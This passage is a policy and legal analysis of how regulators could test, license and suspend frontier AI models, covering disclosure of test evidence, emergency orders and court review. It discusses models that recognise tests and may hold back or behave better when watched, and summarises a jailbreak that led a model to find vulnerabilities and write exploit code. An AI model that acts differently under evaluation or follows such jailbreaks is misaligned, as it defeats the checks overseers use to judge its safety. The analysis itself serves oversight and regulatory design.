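Even a faultless test may mislead if the model behaves differently because it detects that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell test transcripts from real ones, using 746 transcripts. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, rated a random test transcript as more likely to be a test than a random real one about 89% of the time. The weakest models did so about 76% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. Among each developer's closed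 models, the newest did best.

These results show that models can often recognise a test when asked, but this doesn't mean that they act on that recognition. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which reasoning models said they were being tested, with little effect on their behaviour. But it also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the test.

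For test B, this affects the 14 failures more than the six successes. A model that suspects a test may hold back, but knowing that the target is simulated won't let it complete an attack beyond its abilities, unless that knowledge helps it cheat. A high score is therefore fairly good evidence of a dangerous capability, while a low score is weaker evidence of safety. A regulator should be more cautious about relying on these scores to grant a licence than to refuse one.

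Tests of how a model tends to behave are harder to interpret, because they can make its behaviour look either better or worse than it would be in real use. The model might behave well because it is being watched, or badly because it treats the simulation as unreal. The International Network asks testers to report any sign that a model recognised the test, and warns that a model may recognise a test without its output showing this.

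### The case against handing over the test

An applicant that suspects a misconfigured target needs to see it. But a model can learn disclosed questions in training even if its developer doesn't intend it to.

The problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, came from public software projects, which many AI developers use as training data. OpenAI used one of its models to test whether three others, including models from Anthropic and Google, had memorized the problems. All three could reproduce details of some problems or their official solutions. Given only a problem's identification number, Google's Gemini 3 Flash produced exact details of the description and the fix. OpenAI also found that models were more likely to solve problems that were in their training data.

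There, leaks made the scores too high. If a developer trained its model to fail a hacking test, the score would be too low, but the model would still be just as good at attacking other systems. Questions that contain hazardous knowledge would be dangerous to disclose even to a developer that never trained on them.

The regulator could disclose a few sample questions, which would show the applicant how the test works and how the tester scores it. This would be enough to contest a bad scoring rule but much less useful for finding a single bad target. If the regulator picked five of the 20 targets at random, the chance of including the bad one would be only 25%.

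The regulator could also publish the questions once it has stopped using them. Outsiders could then check old decisions, and a regulator expecting this would probably take more care. But the applicant might wait a year or more for evidence it needs now, and the regulator could never publish questions with hazardous content.

An independent evaluator could repeat the test without showing the questions to anyone. NIST already does something similar in a voluntary programme that tests models on what Defense One (2026) calls blind data. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* explains that the aim is to stop models from seeing the test data in advance. The programme starts with image analysis, so it offers an example of the procedure but doesn't supply a hacking test.

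A rerun is the only one of these remedies that also addresses the small sample, provided that the evaluator adds new attacks. If she only repeats the original 20, she will probably also repeat the tester's mistake on the misconfigured target. The cost seems manageable, since ARC Prize spent about $26,000 on Astra's best run with the Standard harness. Simulated attacks may cost more to run than puzzle games, but the licence is worth far more than the cost of either.

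The evaluator also has to be independent of both sides. OpenAI reviewed METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication and, as METR noted, had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on confidential information. METR changed none of its conclusions as a result of the review. But in a licensing case, neither the developer nor the regulator should have that power to block conclusions in a report that a court will read.

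Finally, the regulator could seal the complete logs and let a small number of people read them. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) recommends something similar, with anonymised transcripts and restricted access for independent evaluators. An outside expert could check each of the six successes and find the misconfigured target without the developer's engineers learning the questions. However, she might need the engineers' help to understand how the model behaved. Whether she could work for the applicant would depend on the protective order, a court order that restricts who may read a document.

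For test B, the regulator should probably start with the rerun. If an independent evaluator made 400 varied attempts and the model completed 15% of them, that would settle the dispute without anyone needing to open the logs. If the model completed 30% again, the applicant would have much weaker grounds to object, and an expert could still check the sealed logs for faults that affected both tests.

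### What a court can review

A judge can check whether the regulator explained its method and answered the applicant's objections, but only if the record contains enough information to tell. She won't rerun the test and will seldom choose between two statistical methods.

In *Portland Cement v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the federal appeals court in Washington reviewed dust limits that the Environmental Protection Agency had set for new cement plants. It had relied partly on tests at existing plants, and the manufacturers could not get the detailed results and procedures until after the agency had issued the limits. The court sent the limits back to the agency, objecting to rules based on data that, to a critical degree, only the agency knew.

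That case was about a general rule, and under *PBGC v. LTV* a court cannot require the same disclosure in an informal decision about one applicant. The disclosure requirement would help developers more when the regulator adopts test B and its 25% limit by rule, because they could then criticise the method before anyone's licence depended on it. The requirement may not last, because Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge on the same court, argued in 2008 that it was hard to reconcile with *Vermont Yankee*.

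If the APA's exception for decisions based solely on tests applies, the applicant may not see the details of the tests until the case is in court. The record should therefore be complete, even where an expert could withhold some of her data under *Biestek*.

CAISI has published draft guidance on valid and reproducible tests, which CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes as voluntary. A licensing statute could make the main parts compulsory. The International Network's guide covers much of what a record needs, although it was written mainly for simpler tests than B. With some additions for court review, the record should contain:

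- the purpose of the test and the limit, both dated before the first run, and whether the limit applies to the score or to the model's underlying ability
- the exact version of the model, its host, the state of its safeguards, and any difference from the version that the developer wants to release
- the tools, prompts, reasoning setting, time limit and version of the test software
- every test question and the configuration of every target, under seal where necessary
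- the number of attempts, including abandoned and trial runs, with a reason for each one left out of the score
- the scoring rule, the person or program that applied it, and how often human reviewers agreed with an automated grader
- complete logs of what the model did and how the grader marked it, with a digital fingerprint that would reveal later changes
- any cheating, refusals, crashes or signs that the model recognised the test, and the score under each reasonable way of treating them
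- the score with its interval, the formula, and whether the attempts were independent
- every change to the settings or the scoring rule after the tester had seen results, and the effect of the change
- the names of the people who ran the test, their financial interests, and anyone's right to edit or block their report
- the applicant's objections, the tester's answers and the results of any rerun
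- a list of what the regulator withheld from the applicant, with the reason for each item

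## How much evidence an emergency order needs

Rerunning test B with 400 attempts and assembling a complete record for a court would take weeks. If a licensed model is already helping someone shut down hospitals, the regulator may have to decide within a few hours, perhaps with only a phone call and some screenshots as evidence.

It can be right to act on evidence that thin. If suspending the model costs $10 million a day and an attack would do $1 billion of damage, then, counting only those sums, a suspension is worth its cost on any day when the chance of an attack is above 1%. At 2%, the regulator would be right to order a suspension even though the attack would almost certainly not have happened that day. After a week, the suspension has cost the developer $70 million and the regulator has had time to test the model, so the regulator needs a good explanation if the screenshots are still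 its only evidence.

Emergency orders mostly concern models that people are already using, because the regulator can stop a first-time applicant from releasing a model by not granting the licence.

### Withdrawing a licence under section 558(c)

Under section 558(c) of the APA, a licence holder normally gets written notice and a chance to "demonstrate or achieve compliance" before the agency starts proceedings to suspend or revoke the licence.

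If the regulator had granted the licence in the invented case and run test B a month later, it would have to tell the developer about the 30% score in writing. The developer could then point out the misconfigured target, or strengthen the safeguards and ask for another test. The regulator also can't avoid the rule by waiting for the licence to expire. If the holder applies for renewal in time, a licence for a continuing activity stays in force until the regulator decides on the application.

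The rule has two exceptions. The first is for wilful conduct, which courts have generally taken to include intentionally doing something prohibited or carelessly disregarding the law. A developer that secretly switched off the monitoring its licence required would have no right to a warning. The second applies when public health, interest or safety "requires otherwise". The regulator would need this exception if a new kind of attack had defeated an honest developer's safeguards, and the exception would probably apply if people were already using the attack.

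Neither exception removes any other right to a hearing or to reasons. Section 558(c) doesn't specify how much evidence of danger an agency needs before it can skip the warning.

### Evidence for a temporary suspension

The due process cases are more helpful on that point. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), a horse trained by John Barchi finished second in a New York harness race, and a post-race test found a drug in its system. The state racing authorities suspended his licence for 15 days. Barchi denied knowing about the drug, and two lie detector tests supported his denial.

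The Supreme Court held that New York could suspend Barchi before giving him a hearing. An expert had reported the test result, and the Court thought this reliable enough for an interim measure, even though nobody had yet challenged the expert, who could have been wrong. But the state lost because its law didn't guarantee a prompt hearing afterwards, so Barchi could have served the whole suspension before anyone decided whether he deserved it.

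In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), regulators had suspended a bank president after a grand jury indicted him. The Court accepted a procedure that could take 90 days to produce a decision after he asked for a hearing, partly because the grand jury, an independent body, had already found probable cause.

Under these cases, test B could probably support a suspension of a few weeks, although it is too weak to settle whether the model exceeds the limit. A report from an independent evaluator would be stronger evidence, and an unexplained warning from a competitor would be much weaker. But courts might want a faster hearing for a frontier model than for Mallen, because suspending it could interrupt the work of millions of people.

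### The restriction of Claude Fable 5, day by day

The federal government stopped a frontier model in June 2026 without using any of these procedures. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two share an underlying model, but Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse, including hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a few partners for defensive security work. A person close to the company told the Miami Herald that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it.

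The government then learned of a report by Amazon researchers. The researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets round its safeguards, and used it to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordering it to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model, inside or outside the United States. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg report, says that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but gave no basis for the restrictions. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic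 had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

Anthropic answered in public the same day. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objected to recalling a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people because of one narrow jailbreak. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a statutory process grounded in technical facts. The dispute then went as follows:

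- **14 June.** More than 120 security and technology professionals asked the government to lift the order, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*.
- **15 June.** Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department.
- **16 June.** Bloomberg published the letter, which the government had not made public.
- **18 June.** Two Democratic and two Republican members of the House sent Lutnick twelve questions about his evidence and legal authority.
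- **23 June.** A company called Legion Legaltech sued the government over the order.
- **26 June.** Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again, as Geo News' *Anthropic confirms US lifts export controls on advanced AI models* (2026) reports. Fable 5 stayed off.
- **30 June.** Lutnick lifted the controls on both models.
- **1 July.** Anthropic restored access to Fable 5.

### The evidence behind the letter

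Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Cato Institute, wrote that the government's justification rested on verbal evidence, with no report of an expert-led evaluation. He relied on Anthropic's statement, which said more narrowly that the government had given *the company* only verbal evidence. Anthropic also said it had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis of the order. A written report therefore apparently existed, but the government had not attached it to the order or confirmed that it was the one Anthropic had reviewed. Anthropic had to guess which document the government had used against it, as the railways did in *Abilene*.

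The government gave its account piecemeal. It said a trusted partner had found a jailbreak that gave Fable 5 the capabilities of Mythos, according to CNN's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026). CNN learned that the partner was Amazon. When Lutnick lifted the controls, he said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model. In his letter to the company, he cited its pledges to deal with security risks and to work with the government on standards for future models, according to *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* (Ghaffary and Eastland).

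Anthropic disputed the main point. In its tests, three other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried could produce the same exploit, even Claude Haiku 4.5, which is much weaker. If that is right, the jailbreak got Fable 5 to do something it was supposed to refuse, but didn't let an attacker do anything they couldn't already do with other models.

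The comparison came from the company whose product was off the market, so an official could reasonably have wanted someone else to repeat it. An official could also reasonably have worried on 12 June that a technique which got past the safeguards once would soon expose more of the underlying model, which Anthropic itself says finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other. These concerns seem enough to justify suspending Mythos 5 for a weekend. They are a weaker argument for the second week, because by then the government could have rerun the Amazon prompts on half a dozen models.

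The return of access doesn't show who was right either, because Anthropic had changed the product. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic also says that researchers at CAISI, the government's testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI had reached that view of the old safeguards before 12 June, its view was evidence against the order.

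The restriction fitted the evidence badly. An American can use a jailbreak as easily as a foreigner can, and a way around Fable 5's safeguards isn't obviously a reason to stop Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners.

### Export controls and the APA

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a notice telling one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The Commerce Department has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies that sell semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security. They take effect immediately and without public comment, as Lawfare explains. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the June letter as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

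The order's legal basis was doubtful. According to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Lutnick cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but his order covered foreigners from every country. He also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology. The essay questions whether using the model is an export, because a customer who types a question gets an answer but never receives the weights or the source code. Commerce has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Commerce might reply that a foreign laboratory can collect enough answers to train a copy of the model.

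The House members' letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), concentrated on the evidence. It asked for the factual basis for finding an "unacceptable risk" of military-intelligence use, the technical evaluations behind the finding and the names of the people who had prepared them. It also asked whether unrestricted models had the same capability, whether Anthropic had received the facts and a chance to fix the problem first, and whether Commerce had followed the statute's interagency and public notice process. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law didn't require one (S&P Global, 2026).

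For an ordinary licence, the APA would have required answers to some of these questions. But the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts the government's functions under the Act from most of the APA. Under 50 U.S.C. § 4821, the APA's rules on public comment, hearings, reasons for denials and the withdrawal of licences do not apply, and neither does its chapter on judicial review. Congress has exempted export controls in much the same way since 1949, when the main concern was trade with the Soviet bloc.

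Anthropic might not have been able to use section 558(c) even without the exemption. It had no licence for the government to withdraw, because until 12 June it hadn't needed one. An informal approval before release probably wouldn't count as a licence.

Despite the exemption, a company can still bring a constitutional claim, and in *Dart v. United States* (1988) the federal appeals court in Washington held that judges could still stop export officials from plainly exceeding their statutory powers. Legion Legaltech argued, among other things, that a model's answers are informational materials that the government may not restrict in this way. But suits over exceeding statutory powers seldom succeed, as the Supreme Court noted in *NRC v. Texas* (2025). A licensing applicant would most like a judge to review whether the evidence reasonably supported the decision, but that test comes from the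 part of the APA that doesn't apply.

### Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act

Five weeks later, Jay Obernolte, one of the four House members, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) identifies as H.R. 9925. By December the bill had apparently made no progress and was about to lapse, though a version of section 8 could well reappear in the bill that Representative Trahan is reworking.

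Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also fall into a listed category, such as help with a biological or cyber weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escape from the developer's control.

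The "imminent" requirement is weaker than it sounds, because the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". The risk has to exist now or soon, but the deaths could be some way off.

The procedure has these steps:

1. **Preliminary determination.** The Secretary may issue a provisional order before making a full finding and without any technical assessment. He must consult the new Under Secretary for AI Security but doesn't need the Under Secretary's agreement. The bill sets no minimum amount of evidence.
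2. **Warning.** The developer gets notice, a chance to fix the problem and a chance to be heard, unless the risk is too imminent. If the Secretary skips the warning, he must explain why in writing, serve the explanation with the order and promptly offer a chance to fix the problem afterwards.
3. **Provisional order.** It takes effect when the developer receives it. It has to describe the source of the risk with reasonable particularity, give the preliminary basis for the order and set the criteria for lifting it. If the developer could remove the risk, the order must describe how.
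4. **Hearing.** The developer has 10 days to ask for one, and the Secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of the request. He has to make available "all information on which the Secretary relied" and show that "adequate evidence" supports the order.
5. **Lapse.** The order ends after 45 days, or seven days after the hearing decision if that is sooner. The Secretary can't issue another provisional order about substantially the same conduct unless the facts are materially different.
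6. **Final order.** While the provisional order is still in force, the Secretary can replace it with a final one, which requires a written finding with its factual basis and main reasons. It lasts 90 days. He can renew it any number of times, but must make a new finding on current facts each time.
7. **Court review.** The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which asks whether the order is arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful. The order stays in force meanwhile unless the court suspends it. No court may review a provisional order before then, except on a constitutional claim.

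If the developer asks for a hearing, the Secretary has to decide quickly. He can't issue a final order until he has decided the case, and if he takes more than 45 days, the provisional order lapses. He also needs more evidence as the restriction continues, because he must move from a preliminary view to a written finding and then make a new finding every 90 days.

The bill doesn't define "adequate evidence". Federal contracting rules require adequate evidence to suspend a contractor temporarily, and define it as enough information to support a reasonable belief that something happened. In *Horne Brothers v. Laird* (1972), the appeals court in Washington compared this standard to probable cause for an arrest. If judges applied that definition to the bill, the Secretary could win the hearing without showing that the danger was more likely than not. That standard is reasonable for an order lasting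 45 days, but the bill sets no higher one for a final order, which the Secretary could renew for years.

The Secretary must prepare a technical assessment for a final order only "if the Secretary has published methods bearing on the finding". A Secretary who publishes no methods therefore never has to prepare an assessment. The Secretary may well publish none, since the White House declined to publish even its voluntary framework for reviewing models. Congress could fix this by requiring an assessment for every final order.

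The duty to disclose covers only what the Secretary relied on. If Amazon's report persuaded him and CAISI's tests contradicted it, he would have to disclose the report but could withhold the test results. The bill also doesn't give the developer a fixed number of days to review the evidence before the hearing. The hearing concerns only the provisional order, so a renewal six months later could rest on evidence the developer has never seen. The developer could apply to have the order lifted and would get a written answer within 14 days, but the bill doesn't require the Secretary to show it the evidence.

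The Secretary would designate the hearing officer. Aviation law has a more independent check. When the Federal Aviation Administration revokes a pilot's certificate by emergency order, the pilot has 48 hours to ask a separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, to review whether an emergency exists, and the board must answer within five days. An AI statute could copy this with a small panel of technical experts from outside the Commerce Department.

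### The intelligence report under section 8

Suppose item F reports that someone is stealing the weights through a contractor's account, and the Secretary wants to act tonight. He could issue a provisional order on F alone. The problem arises when the developer asks for a hearing, up to 10 days later, and "all information" includes F.

The bill has no express exception for classified evidence at the hearing, though it lets the Secretary redact published orders to protect national security and send Congress a classified annex. A court could infer that the drafters knew how to protect secrets and chose not to protect them at the hearing. On that reading, section 8 would entitle a developer to see more evidence than *Ralls* did, which required disclosure of only the unclassified evidence.

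The government would answer that Congress's silence on releasing intelligence to people without security clearances isn't an order to release it. It could cite *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), in which the Supreme Court said the President's control over access to secrets comes from the Constitution itself. Judges would probably look for a way to agree. But the bill provides no substitute for disclosure, such as a summary or review by a lawyer with a clearance, so a court that excused disclosure would have to invent one or leave the developer with neither the evidence nor a substitute.

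In practice the Secretary would avoid the question by finding other evidence. He could send inspectors to check the contractor's account, then base the final order on what they found. If the account logs don't show the copying, he has to choose between exposing the source and letting the order lapse.

F also fits the bill's wording poorly. The definition of catastrophic risk mentions the "storage" of a model, but the Secretary's power covers only development, deployment and internal use. Thieves copy weights from storage, so cutting off customers' access to a model doesn't stop them. The Secretary could perhaps forbid employees to use the model until the company had secured its servers, but adding "storage" to the power would be simpler.

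### The June case under section 8

If section 8 had been law, and Lutnick had used it, most of the differences would have concerned reasons and evidence:

| | What happened in June 2026 | Under section 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Danger required | "Unacceptable risk" of military-intelligence use | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage |
| Reasons in the first letter | None | The preliminary basis |
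| Evidence for the developer | Verbal only, according to Anthropic | Everything the Secretary relied on, at a hearing |
| Who had to persuade whom | Anthropic had to apply for a licence | The Secretary had to justify the order |
| Conditions for lifting it | None stated; "until further notice" | Set out in the order |
| Notice to Congress | Four members wrote to ask for the evidence | A copy of the order within three days |

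Access to Fable 5 might not have returned any sooner. If Anthropic had asked for a hearing on Monday 15 June, the Secretary would have had until 15 July to decide, two weeks after access did return. The provisional order could have lasted until 22 July. If Anthropic had instead applied to lift the order, an answer would have been due by 29 June, one day before Lutnick lifted the controls. Anthropic would have benefited more from learning on the first evening which technique it had to block.

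The public might not have learned much more either. The Secretary has to publish final orders and decisions to lift an order, with redactions, but he doesn't have to publish provisional orders. So the letter of 12 June could have remained private, although the decision of 30 June would have had to be published with its reasons.

Lutnick probably also could not have met the test. A report that Fable 5 had found some minor vulnerabilities, most or all of them already known, is far from evidence of a billion dollars of damage. Anthropic would also have argued that other models gave the same help, because the bill counts assistance with a cyber weapon only if it is "not publicly available". The government could have replied by citing a separate clause, which excludes information that people can get elsewhere, but only from "a source other than a foundation model". That wording suggests that Congress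 didn't want one AI model's output to excuse another's. A court would have to reconcile the two clauses.

According to the Office of Rep. Trahan, Section 8 would also be the only power that federal officials could use against a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over an order that bypassed Section 8. But the House bill applies this limit only to actions based wholly or substantially on that risk. Commerce could send the June letter again and say that it was worried about foreign military intelligence. Anthropic would then have to prove Commerce's real reason from a letter that didn't state one. An official who claimed a smaller danger could therefore still use the export rules without giving the developer the hearing and evidence that Section 8 would require for a claim that a model could kill fifty people.

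## Whether limited disclosure can be fair

Under either of the two draft licensing clauses, the regulator would have to show the applicant the rival's test results (item E) or do without them. Other regulators and courts have avoided that choice by showing the evidence to someone who can argue for the affected party but may not tell that party what she has read. Whether this is fair depends mostly on how well she understands the evidence and whom she can ask about it.

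### Protective orders and clearances in nuclear licensing

A protective order lets named people, usually a party's outside lawyers and experts, read a document if they use it only for the case and tell nobody else. In *U.S. Steel v. United States* (1984), the federal appeals court that handles trade disputes ruled that lawyers can't be denied access just because they work in-house. The court looked at whether the particular lawyer helped make competitive decisions, such as setting prices. An AI developer's in-house litigator might pass that test, but the engineer who trains its models wouldn't, even though she would understand a rival's results best.

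The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear plants, has different conditions for different secrets. Someone who wants to read commercial secrets has to need them for the case and sign a nondisclosure undertaking. For "safeguards information", which is unclassified detail about how a plant protects itself against attack or theft, she also needs a background check with fingerprints. For classified information she needs a security clearance. (The law firm Morgan Lewis' *NRC Issues Final Rule Revising Certain Rules of Practice* (2025) points out that the NRC revised its rule on competitive information without asking for public comment.)

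The rules for classified evidence date from 1976. As they stood in July 2026, in eCFR's *Special Procedures Applicable to Adjudicatory Proceedings Involving Restricted Data*, they work like this:

1. A party that can't avoid using classified material gives the others an unclassified notice of its subject, its level of classification and its relevance.
2. If another party has no clearance, the presiding officer can rearrange the hearing or suspend it, normally for no more than 100 days, while that party applies for one.
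3. Cleared parties, their cleared lawyers and any cleared experts they need may read the material.
4. Whoever offers the material must also give every party an unclassified statement of its contents, "as accurately and completely as possible". If the statement is good enough, it replaces the original in the record.
5. The officer admits the original only if it is clearly relevant and leaving it out would harm a party or the public interest.
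6. If a party still couldn't see the evidence, the officer takes its lack of a chance to rebut it into account in deciding how much weight to give it.

The last rule is sensible, though it gives the officer no guidance on how large the discount should be.

Even a clearance doesn't guarantee access. The NRC grants access only if it finds that doing so would not be "inimical to the common defense and security". If the information came from another agency, that agency can veto access in writing. An AI regulator with the same rules could therefore agree that the developer's cleared lawyer ought to read the intelligence report (F) and still have to refuse access.

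The NRC has since overhauled its hearings. According to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear*, a rule published in November 2026 applies to contested cases announced from 3 December. It abolishes the hearing file that NRC staff had to supply and exempts the other participants from disclosing nonpublic drafts and certain internal communications. The NRC justified less discovery in its March proposal, *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (2026), by arguing that technology makes information easier to find. That is true of public documents but not of safeguards or classified information.

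### The closed hearing in *Mothers for Peace*

PG&E wanted to store spent nuclear fuel in casks at its Diablo Canyon plant in California. A local group, San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, objected, and in 2006 a federal appeals court told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to consider the environmental effects of a terrorist attack. NRC staff then estimated that even the most severe plausible attack would probably expose the nearest resident to well below 5 rem of radiation, the yearly limit for an American nuclear worker. The staff had chosen which attacks to treat as plausible with help from intelligence agencies, and they kept those attacks secret.

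The group suspected that the staff had left out a fire in the fuel's zirconium cladding, because the estimated radiation doses seemed too small for such a fire. It asked for a closed hearing where people with the right clearances could examine the attack scenarios. The NRC refused, but it gave the group a list of the documents with the legal ground for withholding each, and let the group dispute those grounds without reading the documents.

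In *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Judge Thomas (2011) upheld the NRC's refusal to hold a closed hearing. He accepted that the NRC might have procedures for one, and that Mothers for Peace's lawyer and expert might hold the necessary clearances. But no statute or rule required a closed hearing, so the NRC could decide that the risk of disclosure outweighed the benefit, even with a protective order. However, he questioned the NRC's claim that judging alternative attack scenarios was impracticable.

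The staff had told the Commission that they knew about the fire and that it didn't change their conclusion. The Commission accepted this, and the court accepted the Commission's account. The group could submit as much evidence as it liked, but it couldn't find out whether the staff had modelled the fire correctly.

The case is weaker authority against an applicant, because Mothers for Peace had no licence to lose, relied on environmental and nuclear statutes, and didn't dispute that the documents were exempt from disclosure. A licence holder could also invoke due process, as Ralls did over its wind farms. But if Congress wants lawyers with security clearances to have access in AI cases, it should require the regulator to grant it, because a regulator that is only permitted to hold a closed hearing can refuse one even to people with every clearance it could ask for.

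### Access to the file in European competition cases

Before the European Commission fines a company for breaking competition law, it sends the company a statement of its objections and then gives it access to the case file. The company can read nearly everything in the file, including documents that help its defence. The main exceptions are other companies' business secrets and the Commission's internal papers.

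European courts enforce disclosure duties fairly strictly. Under *Aalborg Portland* (2004), a cement cartel case, if the European Commission relied on a document it had withheld from a company, the court sets the document aside and asks whether the decision would have been different without it. If the withheld document would have helped the company, the company only has to show that it could have used it in its defence.

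*Commission v UPS* (2019) is a useful precedent for test B. In 2013 the Commission blocked UPS from buying a competitor, TNT, partly because of a statistical model that predicted the effect on prices. The Commission had discussed earlier versions of the model with UPS but never sent it the final one. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, confirmed that this violated UPS's rights of defence. UPS didn't have to prove that it would have won, only that it could have defended itself better. FedEx had bought TNT by then, so the ruling was of little commercial use to UPS. An AI regulator that changed its scoring rule after the applicant had commented would repeat the Commission's mistake.

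Some files contain so many competitors' secrets that redacting them would take months. The Commission can then use a confidentiality ring, in which the company's outside advisers read the unredacted documents and promise not to share them with their client. It can also set up a data room, where the advisers work on secret figures under supervision and officials check their notes before they take them out.

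### The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets, including source code, as well as national security interests and classified information. They may request only the data they strictly need. The article doesn't give an accused company the right to read anyone else's secrets.

Article 94 gives model providers the procedural rights that sellers of other regulated products already have. Before an authority acts against a provider, it must normally allow at least 10 working days for a reply. It must also state its exact grounds. In an emergency it can act first, but must hear the provider as soon as possible afterwards. The article doesn't mention access to the authority's file.

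The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) fills part of this gap. It took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. In a case that may end in a fine, the provider has at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings in writing. On request, it gets every document the findings mention, with secrets redacted. A limited number of named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can read the whole file without redactions, under terms the Commission sets.

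Including technical experts matters because a lawyer or an economist would be unlikely to spot a misconfigured target. The experts can't be employees of the provider. If one takes a job with the provider or a competitor within three years of the investigation, she must report it and give assurances that she no longer has access to the documents and will keep their contents secret. The regulation doesn't forbid the move, even though she will probably remember what she read.

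The ring has several holes:

- In exceptional cases the Commission can withhold a document even from the outside advisers, if the harm to whoever supplied it would outweigh its value to the defence.
- The Commission can give redacted documents instead of using the ring, to avoid disproportionate delay or administrative burden.
- Internal documents of the Commission, the Act's scientific panel and national authorities are off limits, although the Commission may disclose and use what it needs to prove an infringement.
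- The advisers have one week from receiving access to ask for a version of a document that their client can read, and the Commission grants this only if it is indispensable to the defence. With gigabytes of test logs, a week is very short.

The larger problem with using this as a template for licensing is that the ring applies only to proceedings for fines. The AI Act's closest equivalent to a licence refusal is a request under Article 93 to restrict or withdraw a model. A provider facing such a request has the procedural rights in Article 94 and the general right under the EU's Charter to see its file, but no guaranteed ring. The Commission can also order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market, and the provider has no access to the file under the regulation until it receives the preliminary findings.

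The Commission is extending the approach to AI *systems* that it supervises directly, such as those built into very large online platforms. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a draft regulation published on 12 October would also give companies file access through outside advisers, with adoption planned by the end of the year. Courts have had little chance to test this approach because the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information only on 29 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes such requests as a step before formal proceedings.

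### Using a rival's secret results

Suppose item E shows that the rival used the same kind of safeguard as the applicant, and that attackers broke through it in 9 of 12 attempts. The regulator wants to cite this as a reason to refuse the application.

American anti-dumping cases show that an agency can routinely use competitors' secrets. The Commerce Department investigates whether foreign companies sell goods in the United States at unfairly low prices, and both the exporters and their American rivals give it confidential figures. Each side's lawyers can read the other side's figures under a protective order, and a lawyer who breaks the order can lose the right to appear before the agency. The companies also file public summaries, in which Commerce generally accepts numbers within 10% of the real ones.

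An AI regulator could copy this procedure in five steps:

1. Tell the rival that it intends to use the results, and ask which parts are secret and what harm disclosure would do.
2. Give the applicant a summary that identifies the kind of safeguard and attack, the approximate success rate and the reason the results bear on the applicant's model.
3. Let the applicant's outside lawyer and an outside engineer read the full results under a protective order.
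4. Pass their written questions to the rival, for instance on which tools the attackers had and whether the rival left out any attempts.
5. Put the full results and the answers in a sealed part of the record, and state in the decision how much weight they carry.

Commerce's 10% rule would not suit a score close to a legal limit. A true score of 26% could appear in the summary as 24%, below the 25% limit.

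Congress would have to authorise the protective order, as it did for anti-dumping cases. Otherwise, an official who showed E to the applicant's lawyer might violate the Trade Secrets Act. Under the European regulation, a company that voluntarily gives the Commission a document agrees that the accused company may get access to it under the regulation's rules, which include the ring. That is fair to the accused company, but a developer's lawyers may well advise the developer to volunteer less. The Commission also has to decide for each document whether the need to disclose it outweighs the harm to the company that supplied it.

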